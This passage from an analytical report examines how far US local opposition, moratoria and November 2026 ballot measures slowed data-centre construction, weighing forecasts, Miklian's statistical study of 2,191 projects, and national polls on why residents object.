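- about 13% of what was under construction in North America at the end of the year;
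- about 2.5% of the 190 GW that developers around the world have announced since 2024, by Sightline Climate's count.

None of these comparisons is quite fair. The first percentage is too high because the cancelled projects would have opened over several years, and the last is probably too low because most of the 190 GW may never be built. A fairer comparison requires a statistical study, such as Miklian's analysis of 2,191 projects.

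Comparisons in dollars are even less reliable. American developers started $77.7 billion of data-centre construction in 2025, according to figures from the data firm ConstructConnect published by Construction Owners. Data Center Watch's total for projects blocked or delayed that year was twice as large. This does not mean that opponents stopped two-thirds of the industry, because a project's announced value often includes computers and years of phased building, which a figure for construction starts may leave out.

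Another firm, Industrial Info Resources, was tracking $204 billion of US data-centre construction starts scheduled for the third quarter of 2026 (Levin, 2026, *U.S. Q3 Data Center Kickoffs Drive Billions in Project Spending*). That is about three times the investment McLaren reported as halted in the same quarter, though most of the halted projects would have started later. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the delays, cancellations and moratoria as real but only part of what was happening.

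The companies that pay for the largest data centres have not cut their budgets. The top five planned to invest $710 billion in 2026, according to GlobeSt, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised its plans during the year. Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update 07.28.2026* (2026) notes that the bank UBS expects growth in this spending to slow to 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. Spending in 2028 would still be about a third higher than in 2026.

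### The forecast that up to half of 2026's capacity would slip

In February 2026 Sightline Climate forecast that 30–50% of the large data-centre capacity due to open worldwide in 2026 would not open that year. Sightline Climate (2026) tracks 777 projects of more than 50 megawatts each. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due in 2026, but only 5 GW was under construction. A large data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, so the other 11 GW could open on time only if developers built unusually fast. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get electricity.

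The firm attributed the expected delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, but did not say how much of the delay each would cause. It had recorded only nine outright cancellations, far fewer than Heatmap Pro had, so it was mainly forecasting delays.

Of the 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% had quietly changed their target dates (Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026)). Some of the delays forecast for 2026 would therefore have happened without any new obstacle.

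Even if the forecast is right and 30% to 50% of the 16 GW is delayed, 2026 will be a record year, with about 8 to 11 GW opening, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025. Wang told Axios in February that 2026 was on track to beat the previous year's record (Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026)).

The forecast became more alarming as other outlets repeated it. Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an April article about shortages of electrical equipment, and within days several technology sites reported that half of the data centres planned for 2026 would be delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues objected that Sightline had greatly undercounted construction. Sightline had found about 5 GW under construction in the United States out of 12 GW due in 2026, but by SemiAnalysis's count the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that for themselves.

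SemiAnalysis's own forecast for the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1% for data centres that the big cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other developers build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells a rival database, so it has an interest in discrediting Sightline's, and a stable forecast can still be wrong. But JLL and CBRE also found construction growing rapidly in the first half of the year, which makes a collapse in 2026 hard to believe.

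In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported a forecast by Currence with the same figures that Sightline Climate had given in February. Currence is Sightline Climate's new name, according to ESG Today's *Climate Tech Funding Surges on Data Center Demand for Power*, so the July story was neither an update nor independent confirmation. The forecast can't be properly tested until there is a count of what opened by the end of December.

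### Separating opposition from shortages of electricity and equipment

In November 2026, when investors were worried that the elections would slow construction, Morgan Stanley said that about 5 GW of American data-centre capacity scheduled for 2028 might arrive in 2029 instead. It had earlier estimated that developers might be short of 32 GW of electricity in 2028, about 34% of what they would need (EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026)). The possible shortage is about six times as large as the possible delay, but the comparison is loose because the 5 GW reflects national and state politics as well as local disputes.

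Equipment is scarce too. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, three major manufacturers have sold their main electrical equipment three to four years ahead, and buyers pay deposits to keep their places in the queue. CBRE found that equipment shortages and limited grid power are the constraints on building, according to Channel Dive's summary.

JLL puts more weight on local consent than CBRE does. Andy Cvengros, who helps to lead JLL's American data-centre business, said that community acceptance had become "the defining challenge for this next phase of growth". The two views are compatible if the firms are talking about different years. A data centre opening now probably got its zoning approval before most of the restrictions existed, so whether it opens on time depends on electricity and equipment. A developer still looking for a site has to deal with the restrictions as well.

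Opposition and electricity supply are hard to separate, because a data centre's power supply also needs permission. In Fairfax County, Virginia, opponents who failed to stop a data centre then opposed the substation and transmission lines it would need. A developer can avoid waiting for the grid by building its own gas plant, but Data Center Watch thinks this is likely to attract more opponents. Patrizio reports that fewer than 10% of announced projects would generate some or all of their own power, but these projects account for nearly half of the capacity.

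Project Jupiter, a campus planned for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, ran into both problems. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed it through the official filings. Oracle's partners planned two gas-fired power systems, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter federal rules. State regulators doubted that the systems would stay below the limit. They received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months. In April 2026 Oracle replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas. The state refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Oracle has told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expects no power until 2029.

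A tracker could reasonably list Project Jupiter under local opposition, air permits or gas supply. Residents' comments helped bring about the hearing, but state and federal agencies delayed the project. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size but can delay it past its contractual deadlines.

State governments can stop far more data-centre building than a county can. In the summer of 2026, the governor of Texas halted data centres' requests to connect to the grid while the state audited them. According to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update 08.11.2026* (2026), this effectively paused 20% of the national pipeline of data-centre projects, although many of the Texas requests were speculative.

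### Has AI slowed?

There is no sign so far that AI has slowed. The leading companies released more capable models throughout 2026, and the cost of a given level of AI performance kept falling steeply. Data-centre capacity in CBRE's eight markets was 33.7% higher in mid-2026 than a year earlier (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). Computing power will have grown faster, since newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity.

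Rapid progress does not prove that local opposition had no effect, because AI might have advanced even faster without it. Falling costs do not settle the question either, because better software and chips would also have helped a company free to open every data centre it wanted.

Moderate delays would be hard to detect. Suppose an AI company plans to double its computing capacity in a year, growing at a steady rate. If a tenth of the new capacity slips into the following year, the company ends the year with 1.9 times its original capacity, a level it would have reached about four weeks earlier under the original plan. If half of the new capacity slips, the company is about five months behind. A delay of a few weeks would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in when companies release models, but five months might be noticeable.

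Even this overstates the likely effect on the most capable models, because a company short of computing power can protect its largest training run by using less for experiments and customers' requests. Suppose a company has 10 units of computing power, uses 2 for its largest training run, and plans to grow to 15 units and double the run to 4. If delays leave it with only 13, it can still double the run and have 9 units for everything else, instead of the planned 11.

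Google limited how much Meta and other customers could use its Gemini model because it lacked computing capacity, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update 06.30.2026* (2026). Local opposition may not have caused the shortage. A company that believes its future depends on having the best model will probably make its customers wait before it shrinks its largest training run.

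Delays can also move computing from one company to another, because chips and transformers meant for a late campus can go to a competitor whose building is ready. Scarcity favours companies that can pay in advance, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the deposits required for electrical equipment shut out buyers with less capital. Local opposition could therefore hurt start-ups and university researchers before it hurts Google or Microsoft, leaving the most advanced AI in the hands of fewer companies. Morgan Stanley expects slower construction to support prices, which would help companies that already own data centres.

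Some of the computing could move abroad, just as refused projects move elsewhere when other places have room, but companies can't count on this. Data Center Watch now tracks similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa, and American export controls limit where companies can send the most advanced chips.

These adjustments require spare capacity, and data-centre landlords have almost none. JLL puts vacancy at 1%, and CBRE puts it at a record low of 1.4%. A company that loses a site therefore can't simply rent another of the same size. It has to take computing from its own customers and researchers, outbid a competitor or wait.

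The largest training runs are also more exposed to local opposition than ordinary uses of AI in one respect. A company can answer customers' requests from many small data centres, but it is easier to train a very large model on one huge campus, or on a few with fast connections between them. Such campuses are scarce, and they need the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that give opponents the most to object to. If Project Jupiter opens in 2029 rather than 2027, Oracle's customer will have to find the capacity elsewhere in a market with very little to spare. Several such delays at the same company could hold back its largest models even in a record year for the industry.

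## Statistical comparison of data-centre projects with and without local restrictions

About 40% of data-centre projects that face sustained local opposition are cancelled, according to Heatmap Pro figures that Gizmodo reported. Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, expects only about 10% of the projects now under way ever to be finished. If Freed is right, most projects fail with or without opposition. Measuring the effect of opposition requires comparing opposed projects with similar unopposed ones.

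Collections of successful campaigns can't show how projects with local restrictions compare with those without them. In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, a report for the consultancy Carbon Direct, Gutierrez (2026) examined 46 AI projects that opponents had stopped or stalled since January 2024. The surrounding communities were close to the national average, though slightly whiter and better off, and poor or mostly non-white communities were almost absent. Perhaps such communities lose these disputes, but they may also receive fewer proposals or less press coverage. Gutierrez says the 46 cases support no causal claims. He advises developers to engage residents earlier, but every project in the collection ran into trouble, so the cases can't show whether developers who did so fared better.

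Miklian's study does have a comparison group, and it is the main statistical evidence on whether local restrictions stop data centres.

### Matching projects to restrictions

Miklian assembled 2,191 projects from the databases Server Country and Compute Atlas, federal environmental records and the research group Epoch AI. Several phases of one campus count as a single project. All but 35 projects could be matched to a county, and the matched projects lie in 703 of the country's 3,222 counties.

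The restrictions come from an updated version of Bommarito's inventory. Miklian kept those that named data centres, had a usable date and were no longer pending, which left 603 restrictions in 445 counties. Only 11 date from before 2025.

The 445 counties include any where a city, town or township adopted a restriction, even if the county government did nothing. This helps explain why other counts are much lower. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) puts the number of counties with bans at just over 50 in May. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) found 270 local governments that had adopted a moratorium between January and early September. GatherGov, the company Adhikari works for, monitors city and county meetings, whereas Bommarito's inventory includes many townships.

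The inventory is also less reliable than an official register. Its compilers searched systematically only from May to July 2026 and flagged 234 of the 603 restrictions for further checking. Bommarito also runs Server Country, so the project list and the restriction list may both be most complete for the same places. That would make projects and restrictions appear together more often than they do.

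### When local governments act

To study timing, Miklian followed 2,781 counties month by month from January 2017 until each had its first restriction or the data ended in October 2026. Of these counties, 274 had a first project with a known announcement month, and the other 2,507 had no recorded project. There were 325 first restrictions in 326,374 county-months, or about one per thousand.

Local restrictions became much more common once a developer had announced a project. In the announcement month and the five months after it, the chance that a county adopted its first restriction was 1.76 percentage points a month higher than it would otherwise have been. Over those six months, about ten more counties in every hundred adopted a restriction. The increase was only 0.38 points a month in the following half-year and 0.49 points a month after that.

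The study's firmest result is the average increase of 0.89 points a month after an announcement. It barely changes when Miklian compares counties only with others in the same state and month, and it rises to 1.09 when each county serves as its own comparison.

Disputes sometimes begin before the announcement, though. In 43 counties, local news sites had reported on data-centre disputes during the two years before the first recorded announcement, typically ten months ahead, although some of those stories may have been about other places. Coverage seems to bring people to meetings. By the month of the announcement, residents had taken some action in 22 of 95 counties where reporters had covered the project, and in nine of 96 where they hadn't. But coverage made almost no difference to what councils did next. In the following five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted a restriction,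 compared with 10 of 82 without it.

At local government meetings, residents are much more hostile to data centres than the officials who decide on them. *Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) examines nearly 150,000 transcripts of these meetings in 48 states, of which 1,707 discuss data centres. The share discussing them rose from under 1% in early 2023 to nearly 10% by the spring of 2026. When only officials spoke about data centres, the share of favourable comments was almost 25 percentage points higher than the share of unfavourable ones. When members of the public did more than three-quarters of the talking, unfavourable comments led by about 60 points.

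Some of that gap may come from differences between projects rather than between speakers, because residents turn out in large numbers for the most disputed proposals, which officials may also dislike. A language model classified the roughly 10,000 passages, and Rauh and colleagues tested it on the same 128 passages they had given it as examples, so it was probably less accurate on the rest. Still, it seldom confused opposition with support, and such errors cannot explain an 85-point gap. The finding fits Peterson's theory that officials compete for investment, and suggests many of the restrictions of 2026 came from residents' pressure.

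### Restrictions where there was no project

Of the 445 counties with a restriction, 256 (57.5%) had no recorded project. Another 147 had a project by the month of their first restriction, nine got one only afterwards, and the dates are unclear for the remaining 33. Restrictions were still more common in counties with a recorded project (27%) than in those without (10%). Counties without projects make up most of the counties with restrictions because there are so many of them.

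Miklian sees these restrictions as preparation for future proposals, and in some places they clearly were. Escondido, California, had no applications pending when it adopted a 45-day moratorium, and its council called the measure proactive, according to Adhikari. Elsewhere, a project may have existed but been missing from the databases, especially if the developer was still negotiating in private.

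There were no projects under these restrictions, so project outcomes cannot be used to judge them. The restrictions may have deterred developers from applying, or they may resemble the GM crop bans in Californian wine counties, which prohibited crops that few people there wanted to grow. Miklian's comparison of construction necessarily leaves these restrictions out.

### Do restrictions spread?

Miklian tested whether a restriction in one county makes a restriction in another more likely. Miklian used a tracker of opposition groups and treated two counties as connected if the same group was active in both.

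In the raw data, counties adopted their first restriction in five of 54 county-months (9%) during the three months after a connected neighbour had adopted one. The rate was 14 of 202 county-months (7%) when the connected county did not share a border. The usual rate was about 0.1%.

But connected counties are often in the same state and were deciding at the height of the same national wave. Comparing counties within the same state and month, Miklian estimates an increase of 5.8 percentage points for connected neighbours (95% interval −1.2 to 12.7) and 1.4 points for connected counties further apart (−0.2 to 3.0). Both intervals include zero, and the two estimates together rest on only sixteen adoptions. The estimate for counties that shared a news website with a county that had recently acted was similarly uncertain.

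The records of which groups worked where are also weak. Language models checked the sources for 100 of the tracker's entries and found that they fully supported the listing of the named group in seven and partly supported it in ten. Miklian calls the test inconclusive in the results section but refers to a "strong proximity spillover effect" in the abstract. These estimates do not justify that description.

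Places can also act at about the same time without copying one another. After a January 2025 fire at a battery storage site in Moss Landing, California, communities far from the site paused battery projects because they had all heard about it. Bommarito describes how a restriction can also spread through a developer's move, when a moratorium leads the developer to try a neighbouring community and that community then adopts its own pause.

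Meeting records offer more direct evidence of copying. In 88 of the 1,030 places where Adhikari found discussion of a moratorium, someone cited another place's moratorium as a model, precedent or trigger. El Monte, California, for example, used neighbouring Montebello's ordinance as a template. There is little reason to doubt that councils borrow from one another, although GatherGov sells early warnings to developers and so has a commercial interest in presenting moratoria as likely to spread.

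It is harder to show that a local government that copied another's restriction would not have acted anyway. Waterloo, Iowa, adopted a pause seven weeks after Iowa Public Radio reported one in Linn County. But Waterloo's residents had their own reason to demand a pause, having learned that the city had offered a developer tax breaks, as well as land for one dollar.

Restrictions in neighbouring places can temporarily block development across a whole area. Bommarito reports that developers who want to be near Detroit's fibre and power lines face moratoria across much of southeast Michigan. If restrictions reduce the industry's total building, they will probably do so in regions like this, where developers can't avoid them by moving to the next county.

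### What happened to construction

Miklian compared construction outcomes for 898 projects whose county and announcement month were known. A project counted as restricted if any government in its county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the next five months. By October 2026, construction outcomes were very different for restricted and unrestricted projects.

| Status in October 2026 | Early restriction in the county | All other projects |
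|---|---|---|
| Construction started | 18 (16%) | 370 (47%) |
| Announced but not started | 68 (62%) | 347 (44%) |
| Cancelled | 24 (22%) | 71 (9%) |
| Total | 110 | 788 |

The gap in construction rates is 31 percentage points, but most of it comes from the projects' ages. Developers announced 86 of the 110 restricted projects in 2026, so those 86 had at most ten months to break ground.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that restrictions have no effect, and that 60% of older projects and 15% of those announced in 2026 have started. If 86 of the 110 restricted projects but only 200 of the 788 others date from 2026, then 25% of the restricted group and 49% of the others will have started, a gap of 24 points caused entirely by when the projects were announced.

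Miklian therefore compares projects announced in the same month and adjusts for their reported size. The gap shrinks to 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −16.75 to 1.99. The data are compatible with restrictions having prevented or postponed many starts, and also with their having had no effect. When the six-month window is changed to three, nine or twelve months, there are still fewer starts under restrictions, but every interval includes zero.

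A gap of 7.9 percentage points among 110 projects means about nine fewer starts than expected, with an interval from 18 fewer to two more. Nine starts are about 2% of the 388 in the whole sample, and 18 would be less than 5%. Restrictions had therefore removed at most a small part of the construction that Miklian could observe by October 2026, although that part could grow as the 2026 projects reach the stage when they would normally break ground.

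Even this estimate could overstate the effect on the industry if developers move projects elsewhere. In Northeastern University's *Economist Snapshot*, Professor Aldrich says that developers who face organised resistance "don't stop building: They relocate." If a developer abandons a restricted county and builds in an unrestricted one, Miklian's method counts one fewer start in the first group and may count an extra one in the second. This widens the gap between the groups even though the industry has built just as much as before.

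### The puzzle of counties without recorded opposition

Construction had started on 17 of the 71 restricted projects in counties with earlier opposition on record, but on only one of the 39 in counties without any. Miklian had expected the opposite, with restrictions working best where residents had organised beforehand.

After the same adjustments for announcement month and size, projects in the first group were 1.4 percentage points less likely to have started than unrestricted ones, which is practically no difference. Projects in the second group were 20.2 points less likely. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 6.7 to 31.1 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 39 projects in the second group account for about eight of the nine missing starts.

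Miklian suggests that residents often organise only when a developer files a permit application. By then a moratorium may be too late to stop the project, because many moratoria apply only to new applications, as Birmingham's and Independence's did. On this account, opposition is a sign that a project is already well advanced rather than something that helps it advance.

Adhikari's meeting records suggest that places acting before any application arrives tend to choose pauses and studies, while those adopting outright bans usually have an active project to oppose. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that officials who act without public pressure are more determined to keep data centres out, while councils facing an angry crowd adopt pauses that exempt the project in question.

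Poor records are another possible explanation. Local journalists may have written little about some of the 39 projects, in which case the trackers would have missed any protest and the databases would have missed the start of construction. Projects with no reported capacity were about 14 percentage points less likely to have a recorded start, which suggests that starts are missed more often when records are thin. Miklian adjusts for missing capacity, but not for how much attention a project received.

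### Testing the claim that citizens can stop a data centre

Miklian's answer to "can citizens stop a data center?" is a qualified yes. Miklian thinks they are more likely to succeed if they restrict data centres before a developer arrives, act within six months of an announcement, have active local media and have neighbours who have already succeeded.

There is little evidence for these conditions. Councils adopted restrictions at the same rate with and without press coverage, and the estimated ranges for spread include zero. Miklian also says that restrictions in the first six months are more effective than later ones, but the main comparison is between projects restricted early and all other projects, including those restricted later.

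Developers cancelled 22% of the restricted projects and 9% of the others, even though the restricted ones were mostly newer and had had less time to fail. But restrictions can't have caused all 24 cancellations in the restricted group, because ten came before the restriction. Six came in the same month and eight came after it. For nine of the 24, Miklian had only the date of the report that revealed the cancellation, so the developer may have given up earlier.

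The restrictions could therefore have caused at most 14 of the cancellations. Residents' protests may have caused some of the other ten by driving developers away before the council voted. The council may then have adopted a moratorium to keep the next developer out. Money or grid problems may also have ended some projects while the council was still debating.

Matching by county creates a different problem, since a city's moratorium does not apply outside the city. Miklian paired the 110 projects with 134 restrictions, and a county government had adopted the restriction in only 39 of the 175 resulting pairs. Many of the 110 projects may never have been subject to the restriction that put them in the group. If only half were, and the restrictions had no effect on the rest, the true effect on the covered projects would be about 16 points rather than 8. The study could therefore understate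 the effect of a binding restriction.

The 18 projects that started also do not prove that restrictions fail, because Miklian could establish the order of events for only three of them, and two of those three had broken ground before the restriction.

The comparison group is also flawed, because a council can refuse a project without adopting a general restriction. Virginia doesn't allow local moratoria, according to Bommarito, yet it had 11 of the 46 projects in Gutierrez's collection, more than any other state. If a Virginia project failed because the county refused to rezone the land, Miklian's analysis would normally count it as unrestricted. The analysis therefore measures what moratoria and similar rules add, which is only part of local governments' power to refuse projects.

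The short follow-up is the most serious limitation. The median moratorium in Bommarito's inventory lasts a year, so a project that hadn't started by October 2026 may just have been waiting for a pause to end. Only 15 restricted projects had a full year of follow-up. Outcomes after a pause vary widely. Social Circle, Georgia, replaced its moratorium with a special permit requirement within about four months, while 90-day pauses in two other Georgia counties, Douglas and Troup, appear to have expired without new rules. Adhikari thinks that places with finished rules may become more predictable for developers than places that never paused, much as Cambridge did for biotechnology companies.

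Research on solar farms, which have faced local restrictions for longer, is not much more advanced. *Go slow to go fast?* (2025), a review from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found few rigorous attempts to measure how permitting affects the pace and scale of building. The available studies suggest that differences in local rules explain relatively little, except where governments designed the rules to impede solar power. If data centres are similar, a study that groups 90-day pauses for drafting rules with permanent bans will tend to find a modest average effect that does not accurately describe either type of restriction.

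### Data that would settle the matter

If the true effect is about 8 points and precision improves with the square root of the sample size, a study would need roughly 290 restricted projects, rather than 110, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The restrictions of 2026 may well affect that many, but researchers would have to follow those projects until at least 2028 to tell cancellations from delays.

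Researchers would also need to compare each restriction with each project's location, application date and permits to establish whether it legally applied. Bommarito found that 77% of 348 moratorium texts contained no exemptions, but a state's vested-rights law may protect a project even if the moratorium doesn't exempt it. Recording whether each project already had land, power and permits when the council acted would separate serious proposals from speculative ones.

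Even with all of this, restricted places would still differ from unrestricted ones. One way to reduce this problem is to compare projects in places that narrowly adopted a restriction with projects in places that narrowly rejected one. The two groups should be similar, so a later difference between them would probably be due to the restriction. San Marcos banned data centres by four votes to three, and Adhikari counted nine places that rejected a moratorium in 2026, including Little Rock and Tallahassee, but there may not yet be enough close votes for this comparison.

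Differences in state law could serve the same purpose. Support for a statewide ban is similar in Texas and Michigan, but Clark and colleagues found one county with a ban in Texas and twelve in Michigan. Texas counties generally lack the power to zone, so the difference probably stems more from law than from opinion. Comparing projects in places with similar opposition but different powers would show the effect of those powers more clearly, if the researcher also accounted for differences in electricity supply and land prices.

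Researchers could not tell from any of these comparisons whether the industry as a whole had built less. To find out, they would have to track developers as well as sites, recording where each company went after a refusal, how much capacity it eventually opened and how long the move took. Adding up capacity across a whole grid region would also help, because a project that moved between counties in the region would no longer look like a loss.

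## Votes and surveys: how many people oppose data centres, and why

Local officials adopted most of the restrictions in Miklian's study. In the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, residents of about forty places voted on data centres directly, and nearly all of these places chose the more restrictive option. National polls taken throughout the year let us compare these places with the rest of the country and see what opponents object to.

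### Results of the November ballots

Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. The restrictive side won 46. Its median share was about 77%, and it took 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast. Miklian lists 42 questions, 32 binding and ten advisory. Support for the restrictive side on these ranged from 60.1% to 88.3%, with a median of 77.2%.

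All 13 questions on which a "yes" would have allowed or welcomed data centres failed, while 33 of the 34 on which a "yes" meant a restriction passed. These results therefore cannot be explained by people's tendency to vote "no" when they are unsure.

Margins were much narrower when the question was about procedure, as Lundry's averages show.

| Type of question | Number | Average restrictive share |
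|---|---|---|
| Condition on tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Particular site or deal | 6 | 79% |
| Complete ban | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rule that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The one defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where 325 of 430 voters rejected a rule that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project. The rule would not have affected the campus the developer Applied Digital was already building there (Greenwood 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Harwood's mayor, who opposed the rule, objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centres.

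### Why the counts differ

Miklian reports that the restrictive side won every vote. Ballotpedia counts 40 wins out of 41 (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Most of the difference comes from the categories used in the three lists.

Miklian included only questions specifically about data centres. Removing the five procedural rules from Lundry's total leaves 42 measures, which match Miklian's categories exactly: ten advisory questions, six on particular sites or deals, and 26 bans, moratoria and conditions. This excludes the two narrowest wins, in Sprigg Township (53%) and Grove City (55%), both in Ohio. It also excludes Harwood, so Miklian has no defeats. The number of states falls from ten to eight because North Dakota and Wisconsin had only procedural measures.

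Ballotpedia kept the procedural rules but lacks five bans or moratoria and one advisory question that Lundry includes. At least three of these six measures are in Maine, where the secretary of state does not report local questions, according to Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Trackers have to get those results from each town.

### Which places got to vote

More than 100 million Americans usually vote in a midterm election, so these ballots recorded the views of well under 1% of them. The places were also not a random sample, since more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Organisers in Wilmington, Ohio, needed at least 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the turnout at the last election for governor. A town where few people object to data centres is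 unlikely to produce that many. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, and there was no vote.

Legal rules also prevented some opponents from getting a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes a judge's ruling that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not force a referendum on a data centre's tax incentives. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Votes therefore took place where opponents were both organised and legally able to get a question on the ballot, which was not necessarily where opposition was strongest.

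The votes were also not independent of one another. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that one group, Conserve Ohio, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and that all ten passed.

### Party and money

Of the 38 places that Miklian could match to results from the 2024 presidential election, 29 had voted Republican. Most American counties did so that year, so a list of mostly small places would probably lean Republican whatever the subject. More tellingly, support for restrictions hardly varied with party. The restrictive side won 79.7% of the vote in Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump had won 77.0% of the two-party vote, and 82.4% in Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris had won 64.7%.

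Voters had also seen many ads against data centres. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election ads about data centres, almost all of them negative (Otterbein and Thompson 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). Democrats spent $140 million of this and Republicans $28 million. The firm that tracked the ads found none that made an overtly positive case for data centres. The ads were about candidates, but many people who saw them in Ohio, where Democrats spent nearly $28 million, were also voting on a local measure.

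Groups funded by the AI industry spent money too. Build American AI, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, said it had $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres (Moore, *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, 2026). Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026) puts the spending on television ads in Ohio at at least $2.54 million.

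None of these sums separates out what companies spent on the local measures. This matters because a 77% majority is less impressive if residents heard only one side. Jackson County's ban on GM crops passed despite a well-funded campaign against it, and data-centre restrictions might too, though perhaps by smaller margins.

### What national polls found

National polls in 2026 also found widespread opposition, but the figures depend heavily on the question. In March, Gallup asked whether people would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of respondents were opposed, including the 48% of respondents who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in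 2001.

Other pollsters found less opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (*Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, 2026) and Politico (*Poll*, 2026) each repeated a question during the year. Rasmussen Reports published *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* after the election.

| Poll in 2026 | People asked | Where the data centre would be | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
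| Politico, January | Americans | Within three miles of home | 28% |
| Gallup, March | US adults | In their area | 71% |
| Annenberg, ending in March | US adults | In their area | 49% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 1,320 US adult citizens | In their area | 61% |
| Politico, October | Americans | Within three miles of home | 50% |
| NBC and CBS exit polls, November | Midterm voters | In their community | 76% |
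| Rasmussen, November | Voters | Locally | 57% |

Gallup's and Annenberg's results from the same month differed by 22 points, far more than sampling error would explain. Gallup offered four answers, none of them neutral. Polls that include a neutral answer usually find fewer opponents, especially on an unfamiliar subject. In June, few Americans said they knew a lot about data centres (CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026)).

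Changes in answers to the same question are more reliable than the level of opposition in any one poll. Opposition rose by 12 points in four months in Annenberg's surveys and by 22 points in nine months in Politico's. A sample of 1,320 has a margin of error of about three points, so at least some of the rise Annenberg found is almost certainly real.

The exit polls are the best check on the local ballots because they also covered people who voted in November. NBC and CBS have usually shared one exit poll, so their identical figures of 76% opposed are probably a single result, but Lundry reports that a separate Associated Press survey found about three-quarters opposed. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. National opposition was about as high as the median vote in the places that held ballots, which suggests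 that the selection of those places exaggerated the results less than one might expect. However, some people who oppose a data centre nearby may not want to ban it.

Poll results differ most on how much the issue mattered to people's votes for candidates. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in a survey of 1,952 registered voters that OpenAI paid for and the pollster TrueDot conducted, only 3% chose data centres as their most important issue.

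TrueDot also tested the effect of wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Apparently, many people will say an issue influenced their vote unless the pollster makes it easy to say that it didn't.

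### Bills, water and secrecy

Lundry thinks the election was mainly about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it people could see and vote against. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centres, higher electricity bills came first at 23%, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill.

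Gallup's results fit this explanation less well. In April it asked opponents to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth were concerned about traffic, land use and other effects on local life, and a similar share about costs, including utility bills and public money for construction.

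Gallup's other questions gave similar results. Jones found that 78% of people worried about the environment opposed a local data centre, against 52% of those who were not worried. The gap was much smaller for worry about the supply and cost of energy, at 73% against 65%. Bills may have become more important between April and the election, after months of advertising. But TrueDot had listed bills as a possible answer, and people often choose listed reasons that they would not have thought of themselves.

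Tax breaks and secrecy are harder to measure because many complaints about them are about who gets to decide. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who said data centres themselves had. Secrecy can lead to this grievance. The mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed confidentiality agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the review rule, said residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*).

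Secrecy was also prominent in discussions on the website Reddit. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, collected 798 posts and 102,328 comments about data centres and had a language model label each post as favourable, opposed or neutral. Opposed posts outnumbered favourable ones by 2.6 to one. Software then sorted the opponents' arguments into topics:

- use of scarce resources, such as water and electricity (42.8%);
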